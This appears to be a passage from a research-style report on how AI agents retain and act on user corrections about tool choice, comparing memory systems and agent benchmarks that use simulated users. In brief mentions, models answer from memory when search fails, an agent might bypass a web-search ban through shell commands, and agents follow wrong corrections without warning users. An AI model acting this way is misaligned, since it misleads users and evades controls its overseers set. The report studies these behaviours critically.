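The word "our" matters most, because it lets the agent still use web search for a competitor's figures. The rule doesn't cover headcount, so it wouldn't send the agent to the personnel system. A manager who wants it to cover both has to write "our own figures" and name both systems.

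Zhou and colleagues also tested some of these steps separately. Out of 192 test instructions, the system stored 113 of the 120 that were meant to last and none that were meant for one task only, but it fully preserved the meaning of only 105 of the 120. Of another 31 rules, 19 couldn't be checked from what the system could observe, and only 8 of the other 12 ended up with a check that passed every test. Most of a real user's corrections might therefore remain advice that no check enforces.

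### Results on later tasks

The main experiment tested whether corrections from one set of tasks affected the next. The tasks came from ClawArena, where an agent works through long scenarios with changing files, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. Three simulated users, each with their own preferences, corrected the agents during the learning tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without corrections.

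The table shows how often an agent's answer or file broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

| Model and tasks | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
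| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel planning | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel planning | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel planning | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six comparisons, and its task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competing method. But much of the gain came from having good rules. In the travel tasks, showing the agent the relevant rules as text did almost as well as the full system, while in ClawArena, checking cut violations by another 15 to 16 points. Even with the checks, Haiku broke a preference in more than two-thirds of ClawArena answers.

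TellOnce also helped a little when the feedback was about the quality of the work. After learning from 60 coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6 on its first answer to new tasks, compared with 37.0 without the stored feedback. After further conversation with the simulated user, it scored 68.2 with the stored feedback and 62.8 without it. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 1.8 points on the first answer and 0.6 at the end.

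The main limitation is that the users were simulated. In a comparison with five researchers' real sessions, the simulator identified 95% of the moments when the researcher corrected the agent, but its feedback matched the researcher's point in only 67% of them. Real users also change their minds, which the main experiment didn't cover.

The same model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote and ran the checks and scored the final work. Agents with TellOnce revised their work in response to GPT-6 Luna's objections, so its scores may inflate TellOnce's results, although the method was hidden during scoring.

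Rule selection also got worse as the library grew. With 47 rules, the system found 93% of those that applied to a task, but with 497 it found only 80%, and 30% of the rules it selected didn't apply. A rule that doesn't apply could lead an agent to avoid web search in a task where the manager would want it.

### Five ways to make "use the finance database" stick

The manager can preserve a correction without TellOnce. The simplest option is to repeat it, and the most drastic is to change the model.

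| Method | How long it lasts | Main cost | How it can go too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the correction | Until the next summary or task | The manager's attention | The agent applies it to everything left in the task |
| Write it in an instruction file | Every session that loads the file | Space in each transcript, and upkeep | The agent uses the database for figures it doesn't hold |
| Store a permission rule | Until somebody removes it | Little to set up, but valid searches fail | It bars web search for competitors too |
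| Add an automatic check | As long as the check runs | Building it, and extra time or model calls | It blocks good searches if its condition is too broad |
| Train the model on corrections | Until further training | Data, computing power and access to the model | One manager's preference reaches other users and tasks |

Repeating the correction works best just after a summary or in the request for a new task. The manager can also ask the agent to include it in every sub-agent's assignment. But repetition relies on the manager noticing that the correction has been lost, and in the inbox experiment it reduced violations but didn't eliminate them.

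An instruction file removes that burden. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Anthropic recommends adding a line to it when a user types the same correction as in the previous session. Claude can also write its own notes from the user's corrections. Claude Code reloads the main project file and these notes from disk after summarising the conversation, according to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025). Rules for particular folders or file types return only when Claude opens a matching file. A question about revenue may not involve any such file, so the manager's rule belongs in the main project file.

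Anthropic calls these files "context, not enforced configuration". If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either one. It also follows long files less reliably, so Anthropic advises keeping each below 200 lines. Most sub-agents in Claude Code load these files, but the built-in ones for exploring and planning don't, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

The wording of the entry in the file determines how widely the agent applies the correction. "Always use the finance database" would send the agent there even for headcount. A better entry is "Take our own revenue and headcount from internal systems, because the figures have to match our records. Use web search for other companies." Stating the reason also helps the agent handle cases the manager didn't foresee. If colleagues share the project file, the rule applies to their work too, so a personal preference should go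 in the manager's own file.

A permission rule is much firmer. Claude Code enforces it whatever Claude decides, and the built-in sub-agents inherit it. If an interface offers to remember the manager's answer at an approval pause, one click may create such a rule. But a ban on the web search tool blocks every search, whatever the agent is looking for. When the manager asks for a competitor's revenue, the search fails, and the agent may answer from memory, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did when a search tool refused to return results. The ban also covers only the tool it names, so an agent with shell access might download the press article with a command. Pausing each search for approval avoids blocking searches the manager wants, but the manager has to decide every time.

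An automatic check can take the purpose of a search into account, which a ban on the tool can't. A program that blocks queries containing the company's name and the word "revenue" would miss "northern region sales" and stop a harmless search for a competitor's report that mentions the company. A model can judge the request and the query together, but this requires another model call and the model will make some mistakes. In a small test of TellOnce's model-based checks, 45 of 48 judgments were right. To block a search, the check also has to run before it. The version of TellOnce in the experiments could do this, but the plugin that users can install in Claude Code checks the agent's work when the agent is about to stop, so it wouldn't block the search in time.

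For the revenue report, it is probably best to record the correction in the instruction file, with the reason and the exception for other companies, and to add a check before each search if mistakes would be serious. A ban makes more sense if the manager's reason was confidentiality and no search query may leave the company.

### Training the model on corrections

The methods so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, instead train a model on the messages users send after its answers. A model often does better after reading a user's objection, so they train it to give the better answer without seeing the objection.

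For each token of the original answer, the method compares two probabilities:

Aᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

Here, x is the conversation up to the answer, yᵢ is the answer's i-th token, and o is the user's next message. The probability in the numerator comes from the same model after it has also read o. If Aᵢ is negative, the user's message makes the token less likely, and training lowers its probability. If Aᵢ is positive, training raises it. In one example, a user asks for "YES or NO", receives "YES, water is wet" and complains. Training then penalises the words after "YES" but not the correct answer, "YES", itself.

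In the manager's case, x would be the request for the report, y the web search call and o the correction. Suppose the model gives the web search a probability of 0.60 before it reads the correction and 0.05 afterwards. A is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, and training makes the search less likely the next time somebody asks for such a report.

The researchers tested the method on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score for following exact instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard math and coding prompts. The two Olmo models improved only slightly. The tests scored chat answers, so they don't show whether the method would change a model's choice of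 tools.

A correction learned this way takes up no space in the transcript and can't be lost when the transcript is summarised. But training keeps only the change in behaviour, not the wording of the correction or the reason for it. The model might learn to prefer the finance database for its owner's figures, or to avoid web search whenever someone asks about revenue. The manager can delete a bad line from an instruction file, but undoing a bad lesson would take more training or a return to an earlier copy of the model. Mistaken corrections would also go into the weights unless somebody filtered them out first.

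Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted models to individual simulated users. This would keep one person's preferences from affecting everyone else, but it would require a separate version of the model for each person. A company could do this with an open model that it runs, but it can't change the weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT itself, so its practical options there are to work through the transcript and the harness.

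## Testing an agent's response to corrections

The manager can tell from the record of tool calls whether one correction worked. To choose between two agents, or to check that a new model still takes corrections well, a company has to correct each of them many times under the same conditions. Some published benchmarks do something similar, with a language model playing the user, but they mostly measure how much correcting an agent needs or whether it finishes the task, rather than how it responds to a single correction.

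### The same run with and without the correction

The test starts with a collection of wrong tool choices. A company can find them by searching its logs for runs in which somebody rejected a call, redirected the agent or undid its work. For each case, a person who knows the job writes down the right tool, the reason, and the later steps that depend on the choice. This has to happen before anyone sees how the agents behave, or the results may influence what counts as a good response. The cases should cover different kinds of work, because 120 revenue reports would show only how the agent handles revenue reports.

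The harness then restores each run, including its files and databases, to the point of the wrong choice and lets the agent continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes this kind of replay for search agents. The researchers removed one document from a list of search results, reused the logged steps before that point, and attributed everything the agent did differently afterwards to the missing document. Because a model's choices also vary by chance, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a rerun from the same state with nothing changed, which shows how large that variation is.

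Every test case needs a matched run in which the agent continues from the same point without being corrected. Some agents would have done the right thing anyway, so the effect of the correction is the difference between the two runs. If the correction arrives as a steering message, a third run with a neutral message such as "Carry on" can show whether the interruption alone made the agent reconsider.

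A restored run may contain another model's mistake, so the agent under test continues work it didn't do. Mao and colleagues found that agents use evidence differently when the work is their own. Testers can instead start each agent from the beginning and keep only the cases where it makes a mistake. This is more realistic, but a good agent will make few mistakes, and two agents will rarely make the same ones.

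Every agent should receive the correction at the same point and in the same words. As in DynaRev, that point should be set by an event, such as the arrival of the first web result, rather than by a fixed number of steps. The wording should come from messages people actually typed. Each case should have only one correction. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, a system that automatically corrects coding agents while they work. It turned 244 failures into successes, but in 182 of them the agent had received several corrections, so the totals don't show which correction helped.

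The company then scores four things:

| Score | The agent passes if |
|---|---|
| Next call | Its next call goes to the tool that the user named |
| Dependent steps | It has redone or discarded everything that came from the wrong tool, and told the user about anything it can't undo |
| Later choice | It picks the right tool for two new requests, one where the user's reason applies and one where it doesn't |
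| Mistaken correction | It tells the user about the problem before it finishes the work or does something irreversible |

The last score needs its own cases, in which the agent's first choice was right and the user's correction is wrong. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) shows why, although its feedback came from a program rather than a user. Two coding models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, received feedback on both correct and incorrect programs. The larger model broke 4 of 135 correct programs when the feedback was up to date and 34 when it was out of date, which a test with only incorrect programs would have missed.

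The same experiment shows why scoring an agent by how much it changes can be misleading. Given outdated feedback, the larger model edited 81.5% of the correct programs but broke only 25.2% of them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company corrects its agent in 120 cases, each time with good reason, and runs the same cases again without the correction. The numbers in this example are invented.

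| Score | Cases passed, of 120 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next call follows the correction | 108 (90%) | 83% to 94% |
| Dependent steps repaired | 84 (70%) | 61% to 77% |
| Later choice right, after the correction | 66 (55%) | 46% to 64% |
| Later choice right, without the correction | 24 (20%) | 14% to 28% |

If the company reports only that its agent follows 90% of corrections, the statement is true but misleading. In 36 cases, the finished work still relied on the wrong tool in some way, and in at least 24 of those the agent had switched tools as told. In 54 cases, the agent chose wrongly again when a similar question came up. The correction also doesn't account for the whole 55%, because the agent would have been right in 20% of cases without it.

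The worse agent can even have the higher next-call figure. Suppose another agent follows the correction in only 102 cases (85%), but repairs the dependent steps in 96 (80%) and makes the right later choice in 84 (70%). A company that compares only next calls would choose the first agent, and its users would have to find and fix more leftover mistakes.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which gives a plausible range for the true rate after a limited number of cases:

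( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here, p is the share of cases passed, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the later choice after the correction, p is 0.55 and n is 120, so the interval is (0.566 ± 0.090) / 1.032, or 46% to 64%. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but fails when p is close to 0 or 1. If an agent passed all 120 cases, the simpler formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would give 97% to 100%.

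The two later-choice intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the same cases appear in both sets of runs, and comparing them case by case gives more detail:

| | Right without the correction | Wrong without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Right after the correction** | 20 | 46 |
| **Wrong after the correction** | 4 | 50 |

The correction turned 46 wrong choices into right ones and 4 right ones into wrong ones, for a net gain of 42 cases, or 35 percentage points. With b for the 46 and c for the 4, an approximate 95% interval for the gain is

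( b − c ± z × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) ) / n

which comes to about 25 to 45 points. The 4 spoiled cases deserve a closer look. They may be chance, or the agent may have learned something too broad, such as never to search the web.

All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. If 30 of them come from one employee who always makes the same complaint, the true uncertainty is larger.

Suppose the company adds 40 cases in which the correction is mistaken. The agent follows the correction in its next call in 36 of them and warns the user about the problem in 14 (35%, with an interval of 22% to 50%). In the other 26, the user gets a wrong result and no warning. If the company adds all 40 cases to its next-call figure, the total is 144 of 160, which is still 90%.

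### Counting the corrections an agent needs

An agent that needs few corrections doesn't necessarily respond well to them. Suppose agent A picks a wrong tool in 5 of 100 tasks and ignores the correction every time, while agent B picks a wrong tool in 40 and fixes every mistake after one message. With a manager watching every step, A produces 5 wrong results and B produces none, but without supervision A produces 5 and B produces 40. How often an agent needs correcting therefore matters most to people who leave it alone, and how it responds matters most to people who supervise it.

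In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the number of corrections needed. They turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents into tasks that a new agent can attempt. Of the 109 tasks, 48 came from SWE-chat, the dataset by Baumann and colleagues. Each task restores the original code and gives the agent the developer's first request.

The developer's later messages may not fit what the new agent does, so a language model plays the developer. After each of the agent's turns, this simulated user reads a summary of the work and either sends a message or stays silent. Its instructions list what the original developer wanted and what prompted each complaint, so it should object only if the new agent does something similar.

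Another model labels the simulated user's messages. An explicit correction counts as 1, and a nudge, such as a sceptical question, as 0.2. New requirements and neutral questions don't count. If an agent receives one correction and two nudges during a task, its count is 1.4.

A judging model then scores the finished code against a fixed list of weighted goals, and a task counts as solved if the score is at least 0.85. Each of the seven models attempted every task twice.

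| Model | Tasks solved, average of two runs | Solved in both runs | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

The researchers could extract the code from the original sessions for 93 tasks, and it met the 0.85 mark in about 78% of them, so 63% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

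Models that solved more tasks generally needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. One would expect a similar correlation even if no model ever acted on a correction, because an agent that makes more mistakes gets corrected more often and also fails more often.

The count doesn't record what the agent did after a correction. An agent that ignores a correction might receive it again, which would raise the count. But the simulated user may not repeat it, because it keeps a memory of its earlier messages partly to avoid repeating itself. The agent's response affects the final score, which includes requirements that the user added along the way, but so does its programming skill. There is also no run without the corrections to compare with.

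SWE-Together doesn't cover steering messages or approval pauses because its simulated user can't interrupt the agent during a turn. It also leaves out sessions whose main result depended on live services or private credentials, so it is unlikely to include a choice like the manager's, between a web search and a company database.

### Tasks that the user reveals piece by piece

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) compares agents on the same tasks with and without a demanding user. It uses 25 tasks from each of three existing coding benchmarks, which give the agent complete instructions at the start. In the interactive version, a simulated user opens with a brief, vague request and adds the remaining requirements one at a time as it inspects the agent's work. The user's manner is modeled on the most common type of developer in SWE-chat, who writes short, blunt messages and cares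 about exact details. The user can search the code and read the agent's changes, but can't run tests or edit anything.

| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The second column combines two runs of each task. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 20% to 34% for Opus 4.8 and 19% to 32% for GPT-5.5, so the benchmark results don't show which model does better. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the calculation treats two attempts at the same 75 tasks as 150 independent cases.

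SWE-INTERACT shows more than SWE-Together about how agents respond to a user's messages. Raghavendra and colleagues broke each task into small goals and had a model check the agent's work against those goals after every revision. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 eventually addressed over 90% of the goals on average but solved at most about a quarter of the tasks, so progress after each message was a poor guide to whether the final code worked.

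The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. A forgotten requirement was something the user had asked for earlier in the conversation that the agent never built, which is similar to losing the manager's correction halfway through the report. Another 12% of the labels were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, so the agent was hardly to blame for those.

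Many of the user's messages sound like corrections, for example when it says that part of the work "is still off", but they often supply information that the agent had no way to know. The same is true of the mid-task messages in InterruptBench's web tasks. The comparison run shows how well the agent does if it knows everything from the start. A test of corrections instead needs a run in which nobody steps in.

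### Replaying a session with a better-behaved agent

In both benchmarks, the result depends on whether the simulated user objects when a real one would. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested this directly on 89 recorded sessions. Its simulated user works from a list of the outcomes the developer wanted, what would satisfy each one, and what led the developer to raise it, rather than from the developer's old messages. For example, if the developer had complained about an early commit, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also commits too early.

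The researchers looked for actions in each session that the developer had objected to. They then replayed the session with two versions of the same agent, one with instructions to repeat those actions and one with instructions to avoid them. Since the second agent gives the user less to complain about, a good simulated user should lead it to a better score more often than chance. The score combines the agent's success with the number of messages it needed:

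score = s × (r + 1) / (m + 1)

Here, s is the percentage of goals met, r is the number of messages the real developer sent after the first request, and m is the number the simulated user sent. If an agent meets 80% of the goals after three messages from the simulated user, and the real developer sent five, it scores 80 × 6/4 = 120.

With the new simulated user, the agent that avoided the mistakes won 66.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would be chance. With SWE-Together's simulated user, it won 55.6%, which could be luck (p = 0.31). A second model's labels suggest why. In 96% of the replays, SWE-Together's user at some point let the agent continue where the developer had stepped in, while the new user did so in under 6%. But in 52% of the replays, the new user asked for extra work that the developer had never wanted, and an agent can't avoid such requests by working well.

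Simulated users can miss needed corrections and make unnecessary ones. The simulated user that Zhou and colleagues built to test TellOnce mostly objected at the right moments, but it also objected in about 6% of the cases where the real researcher had not.

Kim and colleagues also ranked five newer models on 58 of the tasks.

| Model | Goals met | User messages per task | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
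| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 6.4 | 81.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1% | 6.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 6.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.9% | 6.2 | 71.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 7.1 | 66.2 |

Kimi K3 met slightly more goals than GPT-6 Luna but came last because it needed more messages. The messages include new requests as well as corrections, so the combined score doesn't measure how an agent responds to being corrected either.

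The ranking agreed well with Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' coding sessions. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that their method reflects what real users think. But the comparison covers only five models, which form ten pairs. Kim and colleagues' ranking disagreed with Agent Arena's on one pair, and SWE-Together's October 2026 leaderboard disagreed with it on two.

The best model depended on how the user worked, which is more useful for the manager to know. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks where no request depended on what happened along the way. On the 23 tasks with such requests, Sonnet 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Sol came fourth. The manager's correction is such a request, because it came only after the web search appeared on the screen.

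SWE-WhatIf includes a study with 16 users of coding agents, who supplied their own sessions. Each watched a simulated version of themselves continue one of these sessions with three agents for up to three turns, without knowing which agent was which. Participants judged whether the simulated replies seemed realistic and whether the replays changed their opinion of the agents. They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said their simulated version kept insisting on something they would have let go, which would make an agent seem to need more correction than it does. The study doesn't show when people choose to push back.

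After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 participants ranked the agents differently than they had predicted, and 10 changed their first choice. The most common lesson, which 12 participants drew, was that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session.

The simulated user in SWE-WhatIf reacts only to things for which the recorded session contains evidence. If a new agent chooses a bad tool that the agent in the recorded session never used, the simulated user probably won't object, and the new agent will appear to need less correction than it does.

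The table compares the three benchmarks with InterruptBench.

| Benchmark | Does it measure how many corrections the agent needs? | Does it measure the response to a correction? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Together (Wu and colleagues) | Yes, as a weighted count per task | Only through the final result |
| SWE-INTERACT (Raghavendra and colleagues) | No, because most messages reveal requirements that the agent couldn't have known | Partly, through the goals met after each revision and the requirements forgotten |
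| SWE-WhatIf (Kim and colleagues) | Partly, because its count of messages includes new requests | Only through the final result |
| InterruptBench | No, because every run gets its message whatever the agent does | Yes, through success with and without the message, but the message never objects to a tool |

None of the four evaluates whether the agent makes a better choice in a later, similar case, or what it does when the user is wrong.

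### How closely simulated users resemble people

Evidence on whether simulated users behave like real ones is mixed, even for a single benchmark. In SWE-Together, four people compared pairs of sessions, one with the real developer and one with the simulated user, and picked the one they thought was real. They picked the simulated session 46% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart. But when Kim and colleagues gave a language model a similar task, it could tell whole sessions with SWE-Together's simulated user from real ones almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues' own simulated user was harder to detect, though the model still did much better than chance. The two studies used different replays, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

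Even a convincing simulated user can affect the results. In SWE-INTERACT, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 (25.3% against 22.7%) when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, but Opus 4.8 scored higher (30.7% against 24.0%) when GPT-5.5 played the user. As the user, GPT-5.5 sent more messages, inspected the code several times as often and gave more detailed criticism.

The largest comparison of simulated users with real people is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 451 people to play customers of an airline and a shop in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people.

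The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. The simulated customers also volunteered more details, complained less and changed their approach more often. A simulated manager who sees a web search might therefore rephrase the request instead of objecting to the search. The researchers counted these reactions across whole conversations, not just after an agent's mistake, so this is only indirect evidence about corrections.

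Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person may not make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how simulated users differ from people and asked it to play a more realistic customer in 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Among failed conversations, the customer was the source of the failure in 62% of cases with real people and 40% with simulated customers, while the agent was the source in 25% and 49%, respectively. Simulated users make fewer mistakes, so a benchmark that relies on them will probably contain too few mistaken corrections.

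Results also depend on who does the testing. In the same study, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks when the customers spoke Standard American English and 39.4% when they spoke African American Vernacular English. A company whose testers all write alike may miss a problem that affects many of its users.

Both comparisons with real people involved customer service, so their results may not carry over to coding or to a revenue report. But these problems affect a test with prepared corrections less than a benchmark with a simulated user, because a person has already decided what to say and when. The company needs a simulated user only if the agent asks a question, such as whether the manager wants to wait for the missing month.

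For those conversations, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. In the invented example, the company could ask 20 employees to each handle two of the 120 cases with both agents. If the agents rank differently with employees than with simulated users, the company should rely on the employee results, though 40 cases may be too few to tell apart two agents that perform similarly.
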